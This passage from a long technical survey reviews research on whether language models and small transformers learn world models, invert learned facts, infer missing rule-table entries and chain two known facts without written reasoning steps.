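Beckmann and colleagues overturn one conclusion, that the random-walk network is very far from having learned the street map. Vafa and colleagues counted 20% of its routes in the map test as invalid, but only 8.5%, which would be about 540 of 6,400, contained an illegal turn. Most of the other invalid routes never reached the destination. The strange map therefore came from a small minority of routes, on which the network no longer tracked its position correctly.

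The reply also changes what the compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The network represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures arose later, during the long continuations. They confirmed this by keeping pairs of 12-turn routes fixed and changing only the destination. When the destination was one to four turns away, 98% of pairs passed, but only 17% passed when it was more than 60 turns away, although the network represented the correct position at the end of both routes in 99.8% of all cases.

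A high compression score can also be misleading. Early in training a smaller network, Beckmann and colleagues measured a score of 0.40 when only 1.8% of the network's routes stayed on real streets. The network was consistent because it made the same mistakes after both routes.

Vafa and colleagues' measurements are still valid. By their definition, a network has recovered the map only if it accepts exactly the legal sequences of turns, and the random-walk network does not. A good internal map is of little use to someone who needs a route after many detours if the network does not use that map. The two groups disagree mainly about whether "having a map" refers to what a network stores or what it produces.

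The reply also does not overturn the failures found in the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues studied only the random-walk network in detail, but they ran the same measurements on the others. They could reliably identify 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17.1% in the noisy-path network, and could recover the full set of legal turns for about a fifth. Vafa and colleagues' probe had found the current intersection more than 90% of the time in these networks, so the information is present in some form, but editing it rarely changed the route as it should. Of the three situations behind a local-global gap, a missing rule fits these two networks best, whereas the random-walk network has the rule but makes errors that cluster on unusual rides.

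A much smaller experiment also suggests that the training routes matter. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained networks on four-by-four grids whose corners had new names in every example. The network that predicted random walks formed a map-like representation of the grid, and from the eighth of its twelve layers it no longer needed the list of past directions. Networks trained to produce shortest paths depended on that list in every layer. One of them was perfect on its own task but got only 3.6% of paths right when they ran from one edge of a five-by-five grid to the other. The tasks differed as well as the routes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

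Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller network trained on random walks learned which turns go together long before it could tell similar intersections apart. After 1,500 steps, its representations gave the right set of legal turns for 87% of intersections but could reliably identify only 9% of the intersections, and 3.3% of its routes stayed on real streets. After 10,000 steps, these figures were 99%, 71% and 48.5%, and at the end of training they were 99%, almost 100% and 95%. Complete routes improved only as the network learned to tell intersections apart.

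### Training on more than the next turn

Other researchers have changed the training objective instead of the data. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, start from the fact that a transformer, which can look back at every earlier token, has little reason to gather everything it needs into its current internal state. They add a small second network, which receives only the transformer's current state and the next token, and has to predict the transformer's next state. The training loss becomes

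next-token loss + a × (error in the predicted state) + b × (difference between the next-token probabilities from the predicted state and from the real one),

where a and b are weights. To make its own next state predictable, the transformer has to put more into the current one. Teoh and colleagues prove that if training succeeds perfectly, the state contains everything in the past that matters for the future. The proof does not say that the state leaves out what no longer matters, such as the route by which a taxi reached its corner.

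On random walks, Teoh and colleagues' network scored 0.71 on the compression test, compared with 0.65 for ordinary next-token training. With detours on 75% of turns, it completed 95% of routes, compared with 85% for ordinary training. These results aren't comparable with the original ones, because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one and used a narrower network with 88 million weights. They also tested only on destinations up to 50 turns away, so that the difficulty of long journeys would not be mistaken for a bad map, which fits what Beckmann and colleagues later found.

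When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original tests on Teoh and colleagues' networks, most of the advantage disappeared. The compression score was 0.556 with next-latent prediction and 0.523 without it. When the least likely legal turn replaced 75% of the network's choices, success was 78.5% with the method and 77.5% without it. Although it had little effect on these scores, the method did improve the internal map. A classifier could predict the next intersection for 94.8% of turns instead of 81.9%, and the network confused two intersections less than half as often.

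Multi-token prediction, which enabled networks to choose the right arm of a star graph, has also had mixed results on the taxi data. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) notes that the method is now common in training large language models because it can improve their performance and speeds up text generation.

Teoh and colleagues trained a network on random walks to predict eight tokens beyond the next one. It matched one trained with next-latent prediction on detours, at 95%, but its compression score of 0.64 was no better than that of a network trained in the ordinary way.

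Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried the method on the harder shortest-path data in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. Ordinary training for 30 passes through the data gave a compression score of 0.108, about the same as in the original experiment, so longer training did not help. Predicting four or eight tokens gave 0.119 and 0.114, both within the margin of error. The best result, 0.143, came from predicting eight tokens while also training the network's predicted future states to match its real ones. With detours on 1% of turns, success rose from 69.2% to 73.3%, which is only slightly above the share of rides that would meet no detour.

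Zhong and colleagues also found that training a network to predict further ahead can make it more likely to produce illegal moves. Suppose the training routes include A→C→E and B→D→E. A network that has to predict two steps ahead learns that both C and D lead to E. In a simple model of this case, learning this also strengthened the link A→D, which does not exist. On artificial street networks with 100 intersections, training to predict four tokens reduced the total probability of legal moves from 0.998 to 0.989 per step. Over 20 independent steps, that drop would reduce the chance of an entirely legal route from 96% to 80%. Matching the predicted states to the real ones raised the per-step probability to 0.994.

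So far, changing the routes in the training data has made far more difference than changing the objective. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on the long rides with distant destinations where the random-walk network stops tracking its position correctly, but they did not try it.

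## Inferring unseen facts from a rule that links them

Random taxi rides include every legal turn at every corner, so a network trained on them can learn the map by recording where each turn leads. In Detkov and Thomson's artificial worlds, some moves never appear in training, so a network can predict them only if it learns a rule that connects them to moves it has seen.

### A world with four states

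A person in a room can face any of four walls, numbered 0 to 3. Turning right takes the person from wall 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 0. Turning left does the opposite. The table lists seven of these eight transitions.

| Facing wall | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ? |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |

The missing entry is 2. Turning left from wall 2 leads to wall 1, and turning right undoes turning left, so turning right from wall 1 must lead back to wall 2. Detkov and Thomson test networks only on missing transitions that can be inferred this way from the rule and the training transitions.

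One could also fill this gap by noticing that turning right adds one. To prevent that, Detkov and Thomson used 1,024 states and linked them at random, so the numbers follow no pattern. They trained the networks on 95% of the transitions and never stated the rule.

Other worlds follow a commutative rule, where two moves have the same effect in either order, like walking forward and stepping right in an open field. Under a composition rule, one move equals two others in succession, as a grandparent is a parent's parent. Under a periodic rule, repeating a move three, four or five times leads back to the start. The simplest worlds test a "copy" rule, where two moves always lead to the same place.

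### The same paths with the middle hidden

One path starts at wall 3, turns left to wall 2, then turns right to wall 3 again. In next-state training, the network receives "3, left" and predicts 2, then receives "3, left, 2, right" and predicts 3. In what Detkov and Thomson call compositional training, it makes the same two predictions, but its input for the second is only "3, left, right".

When the input includes the 2, the network's second prediction requires only one fact, that right leads from 2 to 3, so the network can fit the training data by memorising each transition separately. When the input leaves out the 2, the network has to compute the combined effect of both moves. It is also trained on many paths in which "left, right" leads back to the start, so the rule appears directly in its training data.

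Both methods fitted all the transitions in training. On those left out, transformers with next-state training scored 0.4% in the left-right world, indistinguishable from guessing. With compositional training, accuracy on the left-out transitions averaged 96% for the inverse, commutative and composition rules across four network designs, including older recurrent ones. The recurrent networks also failed under next-state training, so the problem is not specific to transformers.

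Under next-state training, 64% of the wrong answers were the state that a different move would have reached from the same starting state. In the four-state world, a network making this mistake would predict that right leads from wall 1 to wall 0, because left does. The training data contradict this kind of prediction at almost every state. It is correct only in the copy worlds, which were also the only worlds where next-state training worked.

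Detkov and Thomson made the transformer 17 times larger, raised the number of states to 8,192 and trained for up to 300,000 steps. With next-state training, the model still predicted at most 0.4% of the missing transitions correctly, compared with 97% for compositional training on the largest world. The paths already contained the information about the rule, but learning it took a different objective rather than more next-state training.

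Compositional training also needs many steps and examples. In the left-right world, a transformer had learned every transition in training after 1,200 steps but took 16,000 to get half of the missing ones right. In a composition world, a transformer got 2% of the missing transitions right when training included 31 examples of the combined move, 24% with 256, and 93% with 922.

Transformers trained with either objective failed on periodic rules, even when training paths were long enough to go all the way round the loop. If a move returns to the start after three repetitions, two seen transitions determine the third, so the number of facts to combine does not obviously explain the failure.

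### Facts that depend on other missing facts

Suppose that forward leads from corner 1 to corner 0, right leads from 0 to 2, and right leads from 1 to 3. If the order of moves does not matter, forward must lead from 3 to 2, because going right then forward from corner 1 must end at the same corner as going forward then right. Suppose also that right leads from 2 to 5 and from 3 to 4. Forward must then lead from 4 to 5, but this can be inferred only after inferring that forward leads from 3 to 2.

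Detkov and Thomson call the number of such rounds of inference the proof depth. The link from 3 to 2 has depth one, and the link from 4 to 5 has depth two, provided no shorter derivation exists. After compositional training on paths of two moves, a transformer got 95% of depth-one transitions right, 49% at depth two, 15% at depth three and 5% at depth four. From depth five on, it did no better than chance.

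Small independent errors would not cause such a steep fall. A depth-two transition follows from three others. Even if the network had to infer all three and then apply the rule, and got each of these four steps right 95% of the time, it would still be right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

Training on longer paths improved accuracy at depth two, which rose by 43 percentage points with three moves per path and reached 95% with four. Accuracy on deeper transitions also improved, but levelled off at about 10% with three moves and 20% with four. A longer path contains more predictions, so the network also got more practice in the same number of training steps, which may account for part of the gain.

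The networks seem to build later inferences on earlier ones. With four-move paths, the transformer took 26,000 training steps to reach half of its final accuracy at depth one, 50,000 at depth two, 102,000 at depth three and 236,000 at depth four. Only 3% of its correct inferences came before it had the necessary earlier ones right, compared with the 11% expected if the timing alone had produced this order.

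### Virtual rooms and family trees

Detkov and Thomson then used images. An agent moved left, right, forward and back through a virtual 3D environment, and the network predicted what the agent would see next. Because the agent could collide with furniture, moving left did not always undo moving right, but the two rules they tested, inverse and commutative, held about 80% of the time. They tested transitions away from obstacles.

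Next-state training got 50% of the missing views right for the inverse rule and 51% for the commutative rule. That is only 9 and 7 points better than shifting the pixels of the current image, the equivalent of a copy baseline, which got 41% and 44%. Compositional training reached 83% and 93%. When the networks predicted a label for each position instead of an image, next-state training fell to chance and compositional training reached 94% and 98%.

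The language experiment used facts about 512 people from Wikidata, a public database, with the names changed. Language models with 270 million to 4 billion weights were fine-tuned on sentences in one of two styles. One style names the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the other leaves her out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both groups of models were also trained on single facts.

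Models trained on the first style got about 1% of the missing facts right. Those trained on the second got 45% for successor and predecessor, which are exact inverses, and 73% for grandparents. The grandparent result is weaker than it looks because the missing fact "Dana's grandparent is Vera" differs little from the training sentence "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". In the artificial worlds, removing the paths that spell out a missing fact this way reduced accuracy from 92% to 50%. That is still far above chance, but the drop suggests that much of the 73% may depend on such sentences.

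Neither style taught the models to get from a parent to a child. A child usually has siblings, so "Dana's parent's child" may not be Dana. Detkov and Thomson tested this in artificial family trees. With compositional training, models got 99% of the missing links right when every parent had one child, 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of having a second child, and at most 3% when that chance was 75% or more. In the Wikidata facts, parents had 2.5 children on average. Most real-world relations are not exact inverses, which limits how far the good results carry over.

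### The reversal curse

The left-right world is an abstract version of a known failure in language models. Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and found that the models could not name the director when given the film, a failure they called the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it as failing to get from B to A under the inverse of a relation that the model learned from A to B. The relation must be inverted when the names are swapped, since "Tom admires Mary" does not imply that Mary admires Tom.

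*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested several remedies. The training data stated many facts in both directions, so a network could learn that the relations are reversible, but stated the test facts in only one. Networks trained to predict the next token scored close to zero on the reverse questions. Networks given masked training, which has them fill in blanks using the words on both sides, scored 60% on comparisons between invented creatures and 86% on fictional celebrities.

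A further test suggests that masked training had not taught the networks to infer the reverse of a fact. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never blanked out the first name in a statement, accuracy fell to zero. Filling the blank in "____ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" already requires getting from the film to the person, so masked training had included the test question in a different word order. The networks' internal states also represented a fact and its reverse about as differently as two separate facts. In Detkov and Thomson's left-right world, by contrast, no training path used a missing transition, so the compositional networks had to infer it from the opposite move.

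Next-token training sometimes succeeds at reversal. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained transformers from scratch on 1,000 artificial families. The training data included every relation for half of the families but omitted the father and mother relations for the other half. A network could work out the missing relations from facts about sons, daughters and spouses.

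All 27 of their networks learned the training facts perfectly. Success on the missing parents depended on weight decay, a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small. With little weight decay, every network failed. With more, some still failed and others were almost perfect, depending on the random starting point. Detkov and Thomson did not vary weight decay in their scaling tests, so the failures in those tests do not show that a network can never learn a rule from next-state training.

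Kim and colleagues also found that the successful networks stored relations in a form that works both ways. If s and o are the lists of numbers that represent two people, a table of numbers M for the relation "husband" gives a score

sᵀ M o,

which is high if o is the husband of s. Flipping M across its diagonal gives a table that picks out wives. When Kim and colleagues changed who someone's husband was, these networks usually updated the related facts too, such as who was the father of the children. The other networks learned the new husband but almost never updated the rest.

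Changing the data can also help. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-weight model's score on reversal questions from near zero to 50% by modifying its fine-tuning text.

### A missing line in a rule table

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, by Andy Gray, appears to show the opposite of Detkov and Thomson's main result. Its small transformers learned a missing part of a rule while predicting one step after another. The task was a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update together according to a fixed table. In the main example, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1. The table has one line for each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, and training never scored the outcome of one chosen pattern.

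Suppose the chosen pattern is 0, 1, 1. In the first row below, cell C has this pattern, so training does not score the network's prediction for C in the second row.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second row | | 1 | 0 (not scored) | 0 | 1 | |
| Third row | | | 1 | 1 | | |

The network predicts the third row from its own version of the second row. If it wrongly puts a 1 at C in the second row, it will compute 0 for both C and D in the third, when both should be 1. The training loss does include those two cells, so the mistake raises the loss one step later.

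A model cannot get the right answer from a pattern's resemblance to known ones, because changing any one cell reverses the outcome. Gray counts a run as successful if it reaches at least 70% accuracy on the unscored pattern. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs succeeded. After 220 passes, 47 of 60 did, and the best reached 100% accuracy. Some patterns were much harder than others, with three of ten runs succeeding for one and all ten for several.

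For a larger table of 32 patterns, Gray left eight unscored and compared three ways of training. Networks that predicted only one step ahead got 63.1% of the unscored outcomes right, about what a network would get by always giving the more common answer. Networks that continued from their own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1, reached 65.5%. Networks that continued from their unrounded probabilities reached 96.7%. Rounding blocks much of the training signal, because a small change in a probability usually leaves the rounded value the same.

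### Why the results differ

In both studies, networks did best when their later predictions depended on something they had inferred, either an unseen position or their own version of the previous row. Networks that predicted each step from the correct previous state did not recover the missing parts.

Even so, Gray's networks had an easier problem than Detkov and Thomson's. The unscored pattern occurs about a dozen times in each row of 101 cells, and a wrong guess about it causes errors that training penalises. The network therefore gets indirect feedback on the missing line, and has only two answers to choose from. Detkov and Thomson's missing transitions occur in no training path, so training never penalises a wrong guess about one. The network has to choose among 1,024 states from a regularity in other transitions. "Rules they've never seen" therefore overstates what Gray's networks achieved,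 since training exposed them to the consequences of the missing line.

Gray's second experiment seems to conflict with Detkov and Thomson's in another way. The network had to identify two operations on whole numbers, such as AND followed by a shift, and apply them to a new number. Gray left each of the 49 pairs of operations out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the missing pair was 41.8%, against 4.3% for the best simple method. Having the network write its intermediate results helped here, as accuracy on one pair fell from 73.2% to 29.1% without them.

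The two findings are compatible because different things were missing from training. Each of Gray's operations appeared in other combinations during training, so a network that worked step by step could use what it had learned about each one. In Detkov and Thomson's worlds, the single step itself was missing, so a network that looks up one step at a time could not retrieve it.

Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, gave networks eight frames of a cellular automaton on an eight-by-eight grid and asked them to predict the next eight. Each automaton followed a rule that the network had not met in training. A standard convolutional network, a type designed for images, predicted 96.3% of cells correctly but only 18.9% of complete sequences. Each sequence had 512 cells, so if errors had been independent, only about four sequences in a billion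 would have been fully correct. The errors must therefore have been heavily concentrated in some of the sequences. We would expect this if the network worked out some rules but not others, and if one wrong cell caused errors in later frames.

In the hardest test, a network needed a line of the rule table that the eight frames did not show. In this family of rules, when a black cell and a white cell both have three black neighbours, or both have four, their outcomes are always opposite. The network could therefore find the outcome for the other colour in the frames and reverse it. A transformer variant completed 71.5% of these sequences when it could look back at the frames once, and 99.5% when it could look back four times. Ordinary transformers scored between 0.2% and 78.6%, and the largest did worst. As in Detkov and Thomson's worlds, the choice of training examples mattered more than training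 time. Raising the share of examples that needed the missing line to 10% helped more than training for three times as long.

A model can infer a missing line of the table from the others only if something links them. In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on automata whose tables they had filled in at random, line by line. The networks learned to find earlier cases of the same pattern in the prompt and copy the outcome. If a pattern had not appeared earlier, the best possible prediction gave every outcome the same probability.

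### From small worlds to large models

Small worlds are useful because researchers know exactly which facts training left out. They also have exact rules and few facts. Ordinary text mixes the two styles that Detkov and Thomson compared, since some sentences name the person in the middle and others say only "her grandmother". It also states many facts in both directions. A large language model may therefore learn some rules from its training text that a small network with next-state training misses, but it is hard to tell whether the model inferred a given fact or the training text stated it.

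The fine-tuning experiments show that a pretrained model does not automatically apply previously learned rules to new facts. The models that Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned had presumably read a great deal about parents and grandparents, yet after reading the first style they got only 1% of the missing facts right. However, these models had at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

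Language models do much better when the facts are in the prompt, where they can process both ends of a relation at once. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes a model that learned to write out its reasoning before answering. To reverse a fact, it could recall a candidate's description, compare it with the one in the question and stop when they matched. This improved its score on Berglund and colleagues' reversal questions, but it still scored lower than models given the facts in the prompt.

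## Chaining two known facts

Detkov and Thomson's networks had to infer facts that were missing from their training data. A model that can recall every fact a question requires can still answer it wrongly. To name the mother of the singer of "Imagine", a model has to recall that the singer was John Lennon, and then that Lennon's mother was Julia Lennon. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Lennon, who links the two facts, the bridge.

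Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure of this failure in 2022, the compositionality gap:

compositionality gap = (two-hop questions missed although the model answers both parts correctly) / (all two-hop questions whose parts the model answers correctly)

Suppose a model can name the singers of 100 songs and the mothers of all those singers, but when a single question asks for the mother of a song's singer, it answers correctly for only 60 of the songs. Its gap is 40%. Missing knowledge cannot explain this, because the measure includes only questions where the model gets both parts right.

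*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) reports Press and colleagues' finding that the gap did not shrink as models grew. It also looks for signs of each step inside LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion weights. Larger models showed stronger signs of recalling the bridge, but not of using it to find the second fact.

### Recent models, with and without written steps

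Small models still answer single-fact questions much more reliably than questions that join two facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between one and two billion weights on 20 two-hop questions. Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-1B answered every single-fact question correctly, but Qwen got only 12 or 14 of the two-hop questions right, depending on the wording, and Gemma got 11. When they failed, the models typically stopped halfway. For example, a model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country might answer "Denmark".

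Putting the facts in the prompt does not always help. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used prompts of seven short sentences. Three gave birth years, three said that one person was born in the same year as another, and the last asked a question. For example, a prompt might say that Ben was born in 1961 and that Dot was born in the same year as Ben, then ask when Dot was born. No model with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens of text reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy of guessing among the three years.

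When models have to answer immediately, GPT-4 gets about a tenth of a set of hard two-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro gets about half. GPT-6 Astra can sometimes chain four or five facts under the same condition.

Writing out the steps makes these questions easier, because once a model has written "John Lennon", it only has to answer an ordinary question about him. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that leading models did better with a chain of thought, though the difference may shrink as models grow. Models can also fail to combine answers they already have. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that on multilingual two-hop questions, models failed up to 18% of the time despite answering both sub-questions correctly.

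Scores on real-world questions are hard to interpret, because a model may have memorised the joined answer from its training text.

### Teaching a model two separate facts

To rule out memorised answers, Balesni and colleagues made up the facts. They fine-tuned four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a city). For 450 pairs, the training data also included a question joining the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and they tested the models on the joined questions.

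All four models recalled the separate facts and did well on the test questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers could measure answer probabilities only for Llama and Qwen. Both gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another question's answer, so they had not made even partial progress that an all-or-nothing score would miss.

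Llama did better when the two facts appeared together. It answered some joined questions immediately if both facts had been in the same training document, or if the prompt contained them among facts about ten other chains. A document that mentions both Russ and Showing may teach a model to link them directly, without going through Hay, so success after such training is weaker evidence of chaining.

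The best evidence that language models can chain facts comes from questions that join an invented fact to a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the joined questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. A model that chained perfectly would have scored about 65%, so Llama made the connection roughly three times in ten. It could not have memorised these answers, because the people were invented for the experiment.

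### Functions applied one after another

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, studied chains of functions instead of facts. Each function replaced symbols according to a fixed table. If one function turns 3 into 8 and the next turns 8 into 5, the chain turns 3 into 5. The inputs were strings of six symbols. Each chain had five steps, and each step either applied one of four functions specific to that step or left the string unchanged, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains.

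Some transformers learned to write the string after each function, and others learned to write only the final string. After training on examples of only about 100 chains of functions, the first group handled all 3,125 almost perfectly. The second group failed on new chains even after training on 2,000. But networks that trained only on one function at a time did not learn to apply several in a row, even when they wrote out each result.

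Ramesh and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of a transformer's layers. To apply F and then G in a single forward pass, a network must compute G in a later layer than F. To apply G and then F in a single pass, the same network would also need a copy of G in an earlier layer or a copy of F in a later one. When the network writes out each step, it applies each function in a separate pass, so it needs only one copy of each.

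The argument is sound, but it does not explain the failure with 2,000 chains. There, each function always had the same place in the chain, so a network could have stored first-place functions in its early layers and last-place functions in its late layers. Ramesh and colleagues prove that a transformer with enough layers can solve the direct version. Training did not produce such a solution, much as ordinary training failed to produce one for four-digit multiplication.

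Direct answers did work when one function replaced symbols and the other rearranged their positions. After training on 250 of 625 such pairs, the network could handle the rest. Ramesh and colleagues suggest this is because the two functions change different features of the string. The result is the same whichever function comes first, so the layers can apply them in either order.

### Putting the facts in the right layers

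The layer-order explanation also applies to facts. If a network stores "Hay was born in Showing" in its tenth layer but only works out that Russ's spouse is Hay in its twentieth, it has already passed the layer that stores Hay's birthplace. Balesni and colleagues note that if networks stored facts in random layers, about half of all chains would be in the right order. A model whose only problem was layer order should therefore answer about 50% of the joined questions correctly, but theirs did no better than chance.

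To test the explanation directly, they trained only Llama's early layers on the first facts, such as Russ's marriage, and only its middle layers on the second facts, such as Hay's birthplace. They then trained all the layers on joined questions and repeated the sequence. The correct answers became slightly more probable, but the model still performed close to chance.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents Hay in two different ways. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to output the word "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to look up a city when it reads "Hay". Nothing in this training requires the two representations to match, so the result of the first step may not work as the starting point for the second. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then reads it as an ordinary word.

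They also tried to make the model recall the bridge by adding a training penalty that pushed its internal state at one layer towards the representation of "Hay". The model learned to do this for its training questions, but not for new ones.

### What very long training adds

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. The training data included all 40,000 facts, plus some of the two-hop questions that join facts within a 95% subset. The other 5% appeared only as separate facts.

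After 14,000 training steps, the network had learned its training data almost perfectly, but it got at most 9.2% of new questions right, even when both facts had appeared in other two-hop questions. When Wang and colleagues trained it for about 50 times as many steps, it answered these new questions almost perfectly, a late improvement known as grokking. But for questions that joined two facts from the 5% that had appeared in no two-hop training questions, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps.

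Wang and colleagues explain the late improvement by how much the network has to store. With 7.2 two-hop training questions for every fact in the 95%, a network that memorises everything has to store 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. A network that chains facts needs at most two copies of each fact, one for the first step and one for the second, which makes 80,000 items. Weight decay gradually pushes the network towards the solution that stores less. With 18 questions per fact, the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished learning its training data. Increasing the number of entities while keeping the number of questions per fact fixed did not have this effect.

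This also explains why the other 5% of facts failed. The network looks up the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later ones, so it needs a copy of the second fact in the later layers. Nothing in training leads the network to make that copy if the fact never appears as a second step.

After long enough training, the same networks could compare two entities using facts they had seen only separately. Comparing two people's ages also requires two facts, but neither is needed to find the other, so a network can look up both in its early layers.

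### A fact that works only as the first step

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues separated the roles of the two facts. They used the same kind of artificial data and tested each combination of "joined" facts, which had appeared in two-hop training questions, and "separate" facts, which had appeared only on their own. All the test questions were new.

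| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | Joined | 100% | 100% |
| Separate | Joined | more than 80% | 97% |
| Joined | Separate | almost 0% | 97% |
| Separate | Separate | almost 0% | 84% |

An ordinary network could use a fact that was absent from the two-hop training questions as the first step of a chain, but not as the second. It learned to use such facts as the first step late in training, after it had learned to chain facts that did appear in those questions. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same order. The model first memorises, then combines familiar facts in new ways, and finally handles combinations that include facts from outside the two-hop training questions.

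Zhang and colleagues tested whether the network represents the bridge consistently. They took the network's internal state for a bridge entity in one question and replaced it with the state for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the network give the wrong answer, so its representation of an entity depended on the fact that had led to it. Later, the swap usually left the answer unchanged, and accuracy on new questions rose at the same time. The network therefore learns to represent the bridge consistently but fails at the second step.

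To see why, Zhang and colleagues examined how the network recalls a single fact. It finds the answer in its early layers, and its later layers only turn that answer into an output. The network still recalled most single facts when its last three layers could not attend to the entity in the question, but accuracy fell almost to zero when those layers could not attend to the bridge in a two-hop question. Training on single facts therefore does not teach the later layers to look facts up, which the second step of a two-hop question requires.

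The looped network in the table uses the same weights for its first four layers and its last four, so whatever its early layers learn is also available in its later ones. Sharing weights raised accuracy on separate second facts from almost zero to 97%, without extra training questions. An appendix gives 60% instead of 84% for the hardest case, perhaps because the networks differed in size. On sentences based on real facts from Wikidata, looped networks scored 74% to 79% when only the second fact was separate, and 62% to 66% when both were. The Decoder reports that Wang and colleagues also got their networks to chain separate facts by sharing weights between layers, though the networks took longer to learn this than to chain familiar facts.

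Looping may help large models too. GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer and can chain more facts without writing out the steps than earlier models can. But OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general ability, and nobody outside the company can test the two explanations separately.

### New facts after training

Sharing layers does not give a network a general ability to chain facts. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained networks based on TRM's recursive design until they could chain separate facts, then taught them 2,000 new ones. The networks could almost immediately answer two-hop questions that used a new fact as the first step. When the new fact was the second step, they usually found the right bridge but failed to complete the question. To answer these questions, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used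 the new facts in combination.

The layer explanation does not easily account for this, because a network that reuses its layers should be able to look up a new fact at either step. The new facts may not yet be linked to the network's representation of a bridge, which would be closer to Balesni and colleagues' account, but the experiment does not test this directly.

He and colleagues also found that long training is unnecessary if the data are varied enough. When they added training questions that used each separate fact as both a first and a second step, the network learned to chain them within 300,000 steps instead of about a million, and it used the same internal route. When the added questions used these facts only as the second step, accuracy still rose late in training, but the bridge did not show up in the network's middle layers, and the network did not learn to combine new facts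 with old ones. A high score on new combinations therefore does not guarantee that a network has learned to go through the bridge.

### How many combinations a network needs

The third explanation for failures on two-hop questions is that the training data contain too few combinations. Dziri and colleagues used the idea of fragment matching to explain errors in multiplication, and *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict which new questions a network can answer.

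John Lennon also sang "Jealous Guy". Suppose a network sees only two-hop questions and their answers, never the singer's name. If it learns for both songs that the singer's mother was Julia Lennon, it has one piece of evidence that "the singer of 'Imagine'" and "the singer of 'Jealous Guy'" are interchangeable. If it then learns that the singer of "Imagine" was born in Liverpool, it can swap the phrases and infer that the singer of "Jealous Guy" was born there too. The coverage of a training set is the set of questions that a learner can answer from it by making such swaps. According to the coverage principle, a learner that relies only on swaps cannot reliably answer any other question.

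One shared question may not be enough to convince a learner that two phrases are interchangeable. If it needs k shared questions, and the task has n different tokens, Chang and colleagues prove that the number of training examples must grow at least roughly as fast as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

For k = 1, this is n². For k = 3, it is about n^2.33.

Experiments tested the prediction on transformers trained on random tables. The first table gives a bridge for each pair of tokens, and the second gives an answer for each pair of a bridge and a third token. The number of examples a network needed to reach 99% accuracy on new combinations grew as n^2.26, where n is the number of tokens, so doubling n required about 4.8 times as much data. The exponent was the same for networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights. For chains of three steps, the exponent rose to 2.58.

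The amount of data needed grows at least quadratically with the number of tokens, largely because the number of facts does too. Each pair of tokens has its own entry in these tables, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of facts to learn. The data needed per fact rose by only about 20%. This is similar to Wang and colleagues' result, in which the number of two-hop questions per fact mattered and the number of entities did not. The finding on model size is more informative, since it suggests that larger networks do not need fewer combinations.

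Results on individual questions also support the principle. With 50 tokens and 10,000 examples, networks learned new combinations much sooner when the training data contained more evidence for the necessary swaps. Some combinations with little evidence were still lagging after 50,000 passes through the data.

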